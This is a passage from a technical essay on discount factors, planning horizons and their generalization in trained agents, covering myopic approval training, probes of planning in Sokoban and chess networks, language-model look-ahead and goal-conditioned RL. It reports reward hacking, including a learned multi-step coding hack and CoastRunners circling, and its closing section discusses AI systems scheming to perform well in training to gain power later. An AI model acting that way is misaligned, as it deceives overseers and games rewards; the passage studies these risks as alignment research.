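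The case for training on approval concerns mistakes in the feedback. With ordinary training, a small mistake in the reward can make a long and harmful plan worthwhile, because training reinforces every step that leads to the mistaken reward. When an agent is trained on approval, each step has to look good to the overseer at the time. An overseer of the boat in CoastRunners, for example, would probably not have approved of steering in circles.

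Ngo's side can answer that someone giving ordinary rewards could also have penalized the circles. The disagreement is mainly about whether people judge actions more reliably than outcomes. In the interview with Filan, Lindner argues that the overseer doesn't need to recognize a hack, because the steps that prepare for one tend to look strange, and rating them slightly lower than normal behavior is enough to stop training from reinforcing them.

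The programming experiment supports this argument, since with the same imperfect rater, the agent learned a multi-step hack under ordinary training but not under MONA. But the rater only checked whether each test was valid and correct. It did not have to predict what the agent would write later, so the experiment did not test the conditions in which Ngo expects approval to fail.

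## How far ahead do trained networks look when they act?

An agent's behavior often doesn't reveal how far ahead it looks, because a learned rule of thumb can produce the same move as a plan. A chess program may attack two pieces with a knight because it has calculated the replies, or because it has learned that such attacks usually win material. Researchers have therefore searched inside trained networks for traces of future moves. They can then compare how far ahead those traces reach with how far into the future training counted reward.

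### Decoding plans and changing them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and output. To decode a plan, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the current activations to predict something about the future, such as where the agent will move ten steps later. They compare it with a probe trained on only the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network, to check that the probe isn't computing the answer itself.

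Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the action changes. They can add the pattern that a probe associates with a different plan, set some activations to zero, or replace them with activations from a slightly different input, which is called activation patching. These tests also have limits. Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that patching can miss effects spread across many parts of a network.

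### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two teams studied a network for this game called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is model-free, so any planning it does is learned. Before each move, it passes the observation through its three layers three times. Its memory has a set of activations for each square of the board.

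In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC and looked for plans in its memory. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

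The team then changed these plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares of the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they changed. With random patterns, it did so about 30% of the time. Similar changes to a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time.

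Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network (a DRC) for two billion steps. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. On difficult levels, changing the activations for a box's next direction redirected the box about half the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82.5% of the time. Failures often involved pushes that would have left a box stuck.

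Both teams set γ to 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps. Training episodes lasted at most 120 steps. The agent earned 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 more for finishing the level, and it received a small penalty for every step. The table shows how much the 10 points count in training at different delays.

| Delay | Weight at γ = 0.97 | Discounted value of 10 points |
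|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 74% | 7.4 |
| 30 steps (the median solution) | 40% | 4.0 |
| 50 steps (the reach of the decoded plans) | 22% | 2.2 |
| 75 steps | 10% | 1.0 |
| 120 steps (the longest episode) | 2.6% | 0.26 |

The decoded plans reached about one and a half times as far as the effective horizon, so 1/(1−γ) clearly did not cap their length. This is consistent with the agents taking the discount into account. Finishing the level after 50 steps was still worth more than twice as much as putting a box on a target immediately, so training could still favor plans of that length.

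### The same agent with more time

Bush and colleagues also made 200 levels in which the first push can make the level unsolvable. A box stands next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The trained agent solved none of these levels. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before acting, it solved the vast majority.

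Discounting does not explain the failures, because at γ = 0.97 the 10 points for finishing outweigh an immediate point at any delay up to about 75 steps. The extra time changed neither γ nor the network's weights, but it let the network extend its plan further before it had to move. Bush and colleagues also produced successes without extra time by adding the pattern for walking into the corridor to the activations. The agent's planning horizon therefore depended on how much computation it did before acting, even with a fixed training discount factor.

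On ordinary levels, the gain from extra time was smaller. Taufeeque and colleagues found that waiting six steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, and waiting more than 16 steps slightly reduced the benefit. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without it.

Their agent had learned to give itself extra time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step carried a 0.1-point penalty. Its plan improved faster during these detours than at comparable moments in other episodes. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early detours. The agent had learned to accept a small immediate penalty for a better chance of finishing the level.

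### A few moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network has a policy output, which suggests moves, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy without the search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

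Its training horizon was the whole game. The value output learned to predict the final result, which may be dozens of moves away. The policy learned to match the moves favored by an earlier version's search, which evaluated positions by the predicted result of the game. The policy's training resembles myopic training on approval, with the search as the overseer.

Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. Each puzzle had a single winning first move and a known best continuation. The researchers counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. Given the first move, a probe on Leela identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

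They then made small changes to the board and patched the resulting activations into the network's analysis of the original position, one square at a time. Patching the destination of the third move reduced the network's confidence in the correct first move by an average amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had much less effect.

Leela's attention heads are components that pass information between squares, and one of them often passed information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. This was one route by which information about the later move influenced the earlier one. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the network's confidence by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%.

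Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, seemed to be near the limit of what the network represented. How far ahead the network looked also varied a lot with the type of position, including whether pieces kept moving to the same square. In puzzles with two promising lines, interfering with the squares of one often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considered both.

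These results come from difficult positions where a few precise moves decide the game, so they don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. Even when it does look ahead, this may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, argues that the network's learned expectations about which moves are generally good override its look-ahead.

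The explicit look-ahead found in Leela extends seven moves, far short of its training horizon of a whole game. But Leela's planning horizon may be longer than seven moves, because rules of thumb can also reflect distant consequences. For example, a network might avoid weakening the pawns around its king because this often loses games 30 moves later, without representing any of those 30 moves. Probes for specific future moves would not detect this kind of foresight.

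### Are language models myopic?

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. The online forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why this is only partly like training at γ = 0. It distinguishes several kinds of myopia. A system with value myopia places no value on later outcomes. Prediction myopia is the equivalent for a predictor, which would aim only to get the next token right. A system that the post calls consequence-blind chooses its outputs without regard to their effects.

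Training does not make a language model's internal computation myopic. Let ℓᵢ be the loss, or prediction error, at position i in a text. Training reduces the total

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + …

with no discount on later terms. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each position can draw on activations from earlier positions. The activations at position 5 therefore affect the loss at position 20, and training adjusts the computation at position 5 to reduce both losses. If the model has limited capacity, it may learn to predict the next token slightly less well in order to predict later ones better.

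During this training, the next input is always the real text, whatever the model predicted, so the model's choice of token can't make later text easier to predict. In terms of discounting, this is roughly like using γ = 1 for the internal computation and γ = 0 for the output.

A comment on the post gives an example using the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose one part of a model predicts the tenth number, 55, and a less capable part must then predict the eleventh, 89. The first part could output 55.0000000000034, so that the decimals carry the ninth number, 34, for the second part to add. Training wouldn't produce this behavior, because the extra digits make the first prediction less accurate and the second part receives the true 55 rather than the first part's output. But training does adjust any computation the two parts share to improve both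 predictions.

Reinforcement learning on whole answers can reinforce a choice for its later effects, because the tokens a model writes during training affect the ones that follow. Without reinforcement learning, a model may still produce the same far-sighted actions by learning to imitate people who plan.

### Preparing for later tokens

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested whether models use this freedom to prepare for later text. A model's activations often contain clues about tokens several positions ahead, and the paper distinguished two explanations for this. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something now because it will be useful later. The second is "breadcrumbs", in which what the model needs for the next token also happens to be useful for later ones.

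One study compared ordinary models with models trained myopically, so that the loss on later tokens could not influence earlier computation. The small model GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, which means computing information early for use on later tokens, but pre-caching became more important in larger models. A forum post describes informal experiments with a similar result. Blocking the influence of later losses made little difference to models with 117 million parameters, but hurt performance more as models grew toward 1.5 billion. The experimenters had no detailed figures, so this is only weak support.

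*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a newer study of the Gemma 2 model, supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It trained simple maps from the model's activations to tokens up to five positions further ahead. If pre-caching made this possible, the maps should have relied most on features that training had developed for later tokens, but they relied more on features that helped with the immediate prediction. Decoding a future word from a model's activations is therefore poor evidence that the model planned it.

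Interventions give better evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", were active. When the researchers suppressed one of these features, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending. The final word was several tokens away but already influenced how the line began. The researchers examined only particular prompts, so the results don't show how often the model plans this way.

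How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on strings from an artificial grammar and on finding paths. It measured how much information the computation before the first output token contained about each later token. This information was mostly about the next few tokens for grammar strings, where nearby symbols largely determine what comes next, but it stayed relatively high for more distant tokens when the model had to find long paths. Ordinary next-token training produced both patterns, so the training objective alone did not set the distance.

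All of these measurements are of activations while a model produces text. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting can also plan in that text, so the planning horizon of the whole system is not limited to the few tokens that its activations look ahead. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which notices and corrects mistakes in its written reasoning.

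### Why planning can fall short

A network can only plan as far as its computation allows. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a smaller DRC with one layer, applied once per step, so it did one round of computation before each move instead of the larger network's nine. With the same discount factor and other training settings, the smaller network was worse at representing distant box moves and at solving levels that need long plans.

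In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the larger network builds its plans. The network starts routes at the boxes and at the targets and extends both until they meet. Each layer can extend a route by only about one square, so a long route takes many rounds of computation, which is why depth matters. The network stores moves up to about 10 steps ahead in one group of activations and moves 10 to 50 steps ahead in another.

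On boards much larger than those in training, the activations for a route faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers made the connections that maintain the plan 20% stronger, the network could complete longer routes. They think the original connections were only as strong as the small training boards required. The size of the training tasks had limited the plans, and this limit could not be inferred from γ.

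Limited exploration can also keep a planning horizon short. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a sequence of actions only if the agent tries it, or something close enough to lead toward it. Suppose a reward requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time and no reward along the way. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. If it never succeeds, the reward has no effect on what it learns, even at γ = 1.

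Errors in value estimates can obscure a delayed reward even when the agent finds it. Both Sokoban teams trained their agents on 20-step stretches, so later rewards could influence a decision only through the critic's estimate at the end of the stretch. At γ = 0.97, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later adds only about 0.05 to an estimate. If the critic is often wrong by 0.1, training will sometimes push the agent toward that reward and sometimes away from it. Raising γ gives the reward more weight but can also increase the critic's errors.

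A high γ therefore does not guarantee a long planning horizon. It is harder to say how much γ contributed to plan length in Sokoban, because both teams used the same value. The clearest test would be to train networks that differ only in discount factor and compare how far ahead their plans extend while still affecting their moves.

### Look-ahead and time preference

How far ahead a network looks does not show how much weight it gives to later outcomes relative to immediate ones. A network that represents an outcome 50 steps away may give it the same weight as an immediate one, or less.

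The follow-up Sokoban study contains a rare direct test of how delay affects a learned plan. Both the discount and the penalty for each step made short routes more rewarding, and the network normally took them. If the activations that represented a route measured discounted reward, they would weaken as the route got longer, but they did not seem to. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network usually took short routes because it finished building them first.

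Researchers tested a network in a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route to the same target. When they set the network's memory so that each route was missing only two squares, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. In this test, the network preferred the route that was closer to completion in its memory, even if it would take longer to follow.

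The network's critic estimated discounted reward, probably by counting the squares on the planned path, but the choice between routes didn't depend on that count. At least in this part of the network, training with a discount had produced a habit that usually favored earlier rewards but didn't involve discounting later ones. An observer of ordinary games could easily have mistaken this habit for impatience.

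Look-ahead and time preference are also separate in chess. Leela's value output gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, so a win in 50 moves counts as much as a win in five. Yet the longest explicit look-ahead that researchers have found in its policy is only about seven moves.

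## Does a policy trained over short horizons work over longer ones?

The Sokoban network's plans faded on boards much larger than those in training, but an agent doesn't have to plan a whole journey to complete it. A traveler who can get from any town to the next can cross a continent by following a list of towns. If trained agents can combine short trips in this way, a short effective horizon in training would not stop them from reaching distant goals. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies when this works, using "horizon generalization" to mean success at distant goals after training only on nearby ones.

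### Learning to reach goals

Much of the evidence comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. The policy takes the current state s and a goal state g as inputs, and the agent earns reward for being in the goal state. One network can therefore learn many tasks, and a user sets a new task by changing the goal.

Training often uses hindsight relabeling, which treats a state the agent reached later in a recording as if it had been the goal. If a robot tries to open a drawer but pushes a cup to the left, the recording can be used as an example of how to push the cup left. Many methods choose the later state at random, with the probability of choosing the state k steps later proportional to γᵏ. The goals are then about 10 steps away on average at γ = 0.9, and about 100 at γ = 0.99.

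In these methods, γ affects both which goals the agent practices and how much it gains from reaching them, so one might expect an agent trained with a low γ to fail at distant goals.

### How short trips add up

Let d(s, g) be the length of the shortest route from s to g. For any waypoint w,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

This is the triangle inequality, and it holds because going through w is one way of getting to g, so the shortest route can't be longer than the one through w. The two sides are equal when w is on a shortest route. Travel time can differ by direction. Falling off a ledge, for example, may take one step and climbing back 20. A distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but can differ by direction is called a quasimetric.

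Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric that depends on γ. To get the distance from a state s to a goal, they divide the discounted time the best policy spends at the goal when it starts there by the discounted time it spends there when it starts at s, then take the logarithm. If each action has only one possible outcome and the shortest route takes n steps, the ratio is 1/γⁿ and the distance is n · ln(1/γ). Each step adds about 0.105 to the distance at γ = 0.9 and about 0.010 at γ = 0.99. Here γ changes only the unit of measurement, so the shortest route is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, as in the maze with one exit.

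A policy has planning invariance if it takes the same action toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on a shortest route to that goal. A planner that supplied waypoints would not help such a policy. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy that always minimizes the remaining distance can have this property if it breaks ties between equally good actions in the right way. This is possible because the first step of a shortest route to the waypoint is also the first step of a shortest route to the goal.

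They then prove horizon generalization by induction. Suppose an agent takes a shortest route to every goal less than 10 steps away, wherever it starts, and now has to reach a goal 15 steps away.

1. Some waypoint on a shortest route to the goal is eight steps away.
2. The agent already knows the best action for reaching that waypoint.
3. Because of planning invariance, it takes the same action toward the goal, so its first step is correct.
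4. The goal is now 14 steps away, and the same argument applies to the next step. It continues to apply until the goal is less than 10 steps away, where the agent already knows the route.

The agent can therefore reach every goal less than 20 steps away by a shortest route. Repeating the argument extends this to 40 steps, then 80, and after seven doublings to 1,280, although the agent never practiced reaching a goal more than 10 steps away.

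The proof assumes that the agent has mastered nearby goals from every state, because one gap can make every route through it fail. It also assumes that no states lie outside the region the agent has mastered, so it covers new combinations of start and goal only when the states between them are familiar. The waypoints must also come from a planner that minimizes a quasimetric, since taking the same action toward badly chosen waypoints doesn't help.

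A policy without planning invariance can be optimal for nearby goals and still fail on distant ones. Myers and colleagues show this by taking a policy that is optimal for every goal up to H steps away and changing it to take a wrong action for one goal H + 1 steps away. The changed policy is still optimal for every goal within H steps, so testing it on those goals would not reveal the fault. An ordinary neural network could have the same fault, because nothing forces it to take the same action for an unfamiliar pair of state and goal as it would for a nearby waypoint.

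### How much success survives each doubling

Real agents make mistakes, so Myers and colleagues also analyze partial horizon generalization. Suppose an agent always succeeds within some starting distance, which we can call 1, and keeps a fraction η (eta) of its success rate each time the distance doubles. In the worst case, its success rate drops to η as soon as goals are farther than 1, to η² beyond 2 and to η³ beyond 4. Adding up the success rate over all distances gives the agent's reach:

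1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + … = 1 + η/(1 − 2η)

After the initial 1, each term is 2η times the one before. The sum is therefore finite only when η is below 1/2.

| η | Reach | Success rate after seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.00001% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | Unbounded | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | Unbounded | 21% |

An agent can have unbounded reach and still rarely succeed at long distances. At η = 0.5, the success rate halves each time the distance doubles, so the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time at 128 times the starting distance. Its reach is unbounded only because each doubling covers twice as much new distance as the one before, which offsets the lower success rate.

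Myers and colleagues first tested the idea in a small maze, using 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of start and goal pairs had a recorded path between them. They estimated travel times from the walks, then repeatedly lowered any estimate that was longer than the time for a route through some waypoint. An agent that followed the corrected estimates had almost perfect horizon generalization.

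They then trained neural networks in the same maze with γ = 0.9. Networks that measured the straight-line distance between learned representations of the state and the goal had an η of about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for a network whose design guarantees the triangle inequality. The networks that gained least from a planner's waypoints also generalized best, as the theory predicts. The exception was a random policy, which is unaffected by waypoints but often fails even at nearby goals.

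In another of their experiments, set in a long S-shaped maze, they trained two networks with γ = 0.9 on recordings of only 10 steps, then tested them on goals more than 100 steps away, where rewards have almost no weight at this γ. The networks computed distance differently, and one generalized better, so γ alone did not determine how well they handled distant goals.

The researchers also trained the four-legged robot Ant on goals at most 10 meters away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods kept part of their success rate, but none generalized perfectly, and the results depended on both the learning algorithm and the network design. In a maze version of Ant and with a simulated humanoid, the network built on the triangle inequality again kept more of its success rate when the distance doubled.

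Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to much longer tasks in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Ant on recordings that each covered only 4 meters, then tested it in mazes of increasing size. The largest maze took up to 4,000 steps to cross, and only their method, of the four they compared, ever succeeded in it. They also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single tasks, such as putting a banana on a plate. The arm made progress on sequences of up to four such tasks, which never appeared together in its training data.

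In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with a humanoid robot in a giant maze, the robot succeeded 26.5% of the time when the training updates linked each state to a mixture of near and more distant waypoints. The success rate was 0% when the updates linked each state only to the next one.

Language models can also fail to apply skills learned on short tasks to longer ones. *h1* (2025) trained a model with three billion parameters on school mathematics problems, then tested it on chains of problems. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised its accuracy on chains of two from 35% to only 39%. Training on gradually longer chains raised that accuracy to 59%, and raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on long chains didn't help, because the model solved them too rarely to learn much.

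### When practicing distant goals makes nearby ones harder

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) show in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that training an agent to reach distant goals, for example by raising γ in hindsight relabeling, can make it worse even at reaching nearby ones.

Distant goals are harder to reach regardless of how a policy was trained, so a simple comparison could not isolate the effect of training. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at different distances, then tested each one with an oracle planner, a program that always has the best route. The planner gave the policy a series of subgoals, each a fixed number of steps away. Every policy therefore had the same overall task and only had to reach nearby subgoals, so the policies differed only in their training.

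Policies trained by behavioral cloning, which teaches a network to copy the recorded action for each state and goal, became much worse as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also got worse, but usually by less, and the amount depended on the training objective.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to how much a goal reveals about the next action. Suppose a robot has to move three cubes, and its training data contains all six orders equally often. The table shows how much each training goal reveals about which cube the robot moved first.

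| Training goal | What it reveals about the first cube | Information |
|---|---|---|
| One cube moved | Exactly which one it was | 1.58 bits |
| Two cubes moved | It was one of these two | 0.58 bits |
| All three moved | Nothing | 0 bits |

More generally, Zhou and colleagues prove that the mutual information between action and goal, given the current state, never increases as the goal gets farther away, if the recorded actions depended only on the state at the time. It decreases when different first actions lead to the same later state, which happens when a task's steps can be done in several orders, as with the cubes, or when someone makes a mistake and later corrects it.

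When most training goals are of little help in predicting the next action, a network can imitate the data well while barely using the goal. The same network also handles nearby goals, so it may barely use those either. Zhou and colleagues measured how much small changes in the goal and in the state affected the policy's action. When training goals were more distant, the goal accounted for a smaller share of this effect, even when the test goal was nearby.

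Reinforcement learning has a second source of information, the estimated value of each action. Zhou and colleagues compare the policy that training aims for with one that ignores the goal, and prove a bound on the average squared difference between them:

difference² ≤ (average squared spread of Q) / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

The spread of Q is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values of the available actions, and α controls how strongly those values influence the policy. I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between action and goal, given the state. Pure imitation has only the mutual information term, so it depends heavily on informative goals.

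The first term also shrinks with distance when γ is below 1, because discounting reduces the values of all actions. Raising γ can help the policy by slowing this decline, but if γ also determines the training goals, raising it can hurt the same policy by making those goals more distant and less informative.

The distance to the training goals only partly explains how well a policy performs. When goals k steps ahead were drawn with weight γᵏ, policies sometimes performed well even though some of those goals were far away. Replacing some goals with unrelated states, which carry no information about the action, worsened every algorithm's performance.

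Zhou and colleagues also reduced the problem by training a teacher policy on nearby goals only. They then trained the main policy to respond to small changes in the state as the teacher did. In an environment with three cubes, this raised average success from 4% to 30%. On the simple task of moving one cube, success rose from 18% to 74%.

These results are compatible with the proof of horizon generalization, which assumes that the agent has mastered nearby goals. Practicing distant goals can make it worse at nearby ones. With a planner supplying subgoals, an imitation policy trained on short trips could complete a long task better than one trained on long trips, the opposite of what one would expect if the training horizon set a limit.

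### Episodes longer than those in training

Developers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for doing this. The limit may be part of the task, as when a robot has to run as far as it can in 1,000 steps. Or the task may have no limit, and developers reset the environment only to give the agent more varied experience.

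If the time limit is part of the task, the training algorithm should value the last step at just its reward, r. If the limit is set only for convenience, the algorithm should use r + γV(s′), as at any other step, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Pardo and colleagues call the second approach partial-episode bootstrapping, and say that developers often mistakenly treat a limit set for convenience as a real ending.

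The comparison used a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and training episodes last at most three steps. All agents trained with γ = 0.99.

| Treatment of the three-step limit | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| A real ending, with no clock in the input | Head for the nearer goal, even without enough time to reach it |
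| A real ending, with the remaining time in the input | Head for the nearer goal if there is time, and otherwise stay put |
| A convenience, with bootstrapping | Head for the more rewarding goal, however far away |

The last agent learned to reach goals more than three steps away because its value estimates carried information from one episode to another. One episode might begin next to the reward of 50 and teach the agent that this position is valuable. When another episode ends there, the agent uses that estimate to learn that positions farther away are valuable too.

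With bootstrapping, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained on episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A robot that always avoids falling in the near future can hop indefinitely, so it doesn't need a million steps of foresight. In another task, agents learned to push a cube to targets in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, agents trained with bootstrapping reached many more targets than those trained without it.

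An agent that observes the remaining time can learn to behave differently near the end of an episode. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and -1 for every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but the agent can't learn this without some way to tell the time. Pardo and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Hopper on 300-step episodes and let it observe the remaining time. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little more distance, and would have fallen if the episode had continued.

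A policy that takes a clock as input may be dangerous to run for longer than its training episodes. Its behavior depends on the clock, so anyone who removes the time limit also has to decide what the clock should show. An agent without a clock may still be able to infer the time. Pardo and colleagues note that other observations, such as the distance traveled, can reveal it, and a network with memory might also track how long the episode has lasted. Whether the agent's goals extend past the end of the episode is a separate question.

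Recent work on time-aware robots mainly concerns the speed of events, not the time left in an episode. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trained robot policies on observations 0.1 seconds apart and tested them with other intervals. Its method succeeded 77.5% of the time with one type of policy, compared with 62.1% for the best alternative that also received the time between observations. *Chronos Policy* (2026) has a similar test, where a robot must pick up objects from a conveyor belt whose speed varies. These policies can adapt to different timing, but the tests don't show how they would behave beyond the end of a training episode.

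### Agents trained with different discount factors

The most direct test of whether γ's effect carries over to unfamiliar environments would be to train agents that differ only in their discount factor, then let them choose between earlier and later rewards in such environments. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest, *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), tested agents on the same kind of task they had trained on.

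The agents moved around a simulated world with two patches of food. Each step in a patch earned about 1% less reward than the one before, and a patch refilled when the agent entered the other one. The agent therefore had to decide when to leave for the other patch, earning nothing on the way. The color of each patch showed how much reward was left.

Without discounting, the best rule is to leave a patch when its reward falls below the average reward per step, including travel time. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem. Discounting favors staying longer because the reward from the next patch comes later. The agents took about 58 steps to travel between patches, and at γ = 0.99, for example, a reward 58 steps away has 56% of its full weight.

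Wispinski and colleagues trained three agents at each of four discount factors (γ). On average, the agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than the undiscounted rule recommends, and each 0.001 increase in γ was associated with a reduction of about 2.8 steps in this excess. The researchers then calculated the best time to leave for each agent's own γ. The agents stayed only 0.9 steps longer than this on average, and the difference was not statistically significant.

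This is good evidence that γ can affect a trained agent's choices about delay. The experiment had only 12 agents, so it could have missed a difference of a few steps. The match was still close, since a few steps is small compared with the average of about 122 steps that the agents stayed in a patch.

The tests don't show that the agents had acquired a general time preference. The test distances of 6 to 12 meters were within the training range of 5 to 12 meters. An agent could have learned to leave a patch when it reached a certain shade, and to wait for a darker shade when the journey was longer. γ would have determined those shades during training, but the agent might have no corresponding rule for a choice that didn't involve colored patches.

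Planning agents with a built-in discount are easier to predict. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a planner with different discount functions on a choice between an instant and a delayed reward. With one hyperbolic function, the planner planned at every step to take the instant reward once more and then leave for the delayed one, so it never left. With a function whose effective horizon grew over time, it took the instant reward at first and later switched to the delayed one. In both cases, the planner used the discount to calculate each action, so the results don't show what a network would learn from training with a discount.

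A proper test would give agents trained at different discount factors the same new choices, such as a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 later. If the agents had adopted the discount from training, each should wait for the larger reward only up to the half-life of its discount, so an agent trained at γ = 0.999 should wait about 100 times as long as one trained at γ = 0.9. If they all waited equally long, the training discount probably hadn't carried over to this kind of choice.

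Even a difference between the agents might not reflect a difference in discounting. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that slower growth in a reward produces the same choices as faster discounting. An agent might refuse to wait because it had learned to expect slow growth or a risk of loss, like the power cuts in the greenhouse. Experimenters would need to vary growth and risk separately from delay, and check that every agent could reach the later reward when it was the only one available.

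### Reaching a distant goal and preferring it

The last check is necessary because an agent that can reach a distant goal may not prefer it. In the experiments on horizon generalization, the researchers chose the goals, so the results show how well the agents could reach them but not whether the agents would have chosen a distant goal over a closer one.

The same network can perform well over long distances and still favor early rewards. In Zheng and colleagues' method, a goal's value is proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance to the goal. When outcomes are certain, e⁻ᵈ equals γⁿ for a goal n steps away. If the network has learned these distances perfectly at γ = 0.9, an agent told to go to a goal 50 steps away takes the shortest route, as it would with any other γ between 0 and 1.

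Suppose the developers use the network's values to choose between two goals, one worth 1 that is five steps away and one worth 10 that is 50 steps away. At γ = 0.9, the nearer goal has a discounted value of 0.59 and the farther one 0.05, so the agent goes to the nearer goal. At γ = 0.99, it would choose the farther one. In this example, γ affects which goal the agent picks but not its ability to get there.

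Training with a low γ therefore doesn't rule out long projects if a user or another program sets the agent's goals. The user could give the agent a distant goal directly, or the program could divide that goal into nearby subgoals, as the oracle planner did. Conversely, an agent may always wait for the larger reward in a simple choice and still get lost on the way to a goal 1,000 steps away.

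## Would an agent with goals of its own adopt the training discount rate?

In the experiments on distant goals, people or planning programs set the agents' goals, but an agent might instead learn its own. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that highly capable systems could learn to plan toward internal goals that apply well beyond the situations they encountered in training. Such an agent would need some way to weigh an outcome tomorrow against one next year, even if nothing in its training lasted more than an hour.

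Suppose the greenhouse agent learned in a simulator, with γ = 0.99 and one-week episodes of 1,008 steps, and that it now wants tomatoes. It might want only this week's tomatoes, value each day's harvest less than the previous day's, or want as many tomatoes as possible over all time.

### What training can penalize

Training directly influences how the agent trades early outcomes against later ones within an episode. If the agent gives up 1 kilogram of tomatoes to get 10 kilograms 300 steps later, the usual update at γ = 0.99 makes that choice less likely. This influence is strongest when such choices come up often, as they did for the agents that moved between patches of food, which left each patch close to the best time for their own γ.

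Training puts no such pressure on preferences about anything after the episode. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI system might perform well in training to gain power later, which would require a goal that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action during which training directly penalizes a system for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this period can't exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

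The incentivized episode may not match what developers call an episode. For example, they may call a single conversation an episode, while outer-loop selection favors models that give up reward in one conversation to get more in the next.

Many goals can be consistent with the same training rewards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls these goals the training-compatible goal set. For the greenhouse agent, this set could include goals that differ only in how much weight they give to outcomes after the episode. The table shows what three agents with such goals would choose at the last step of an episode if offered 1 kilogram of tomatoes now or 5 kilograms later.

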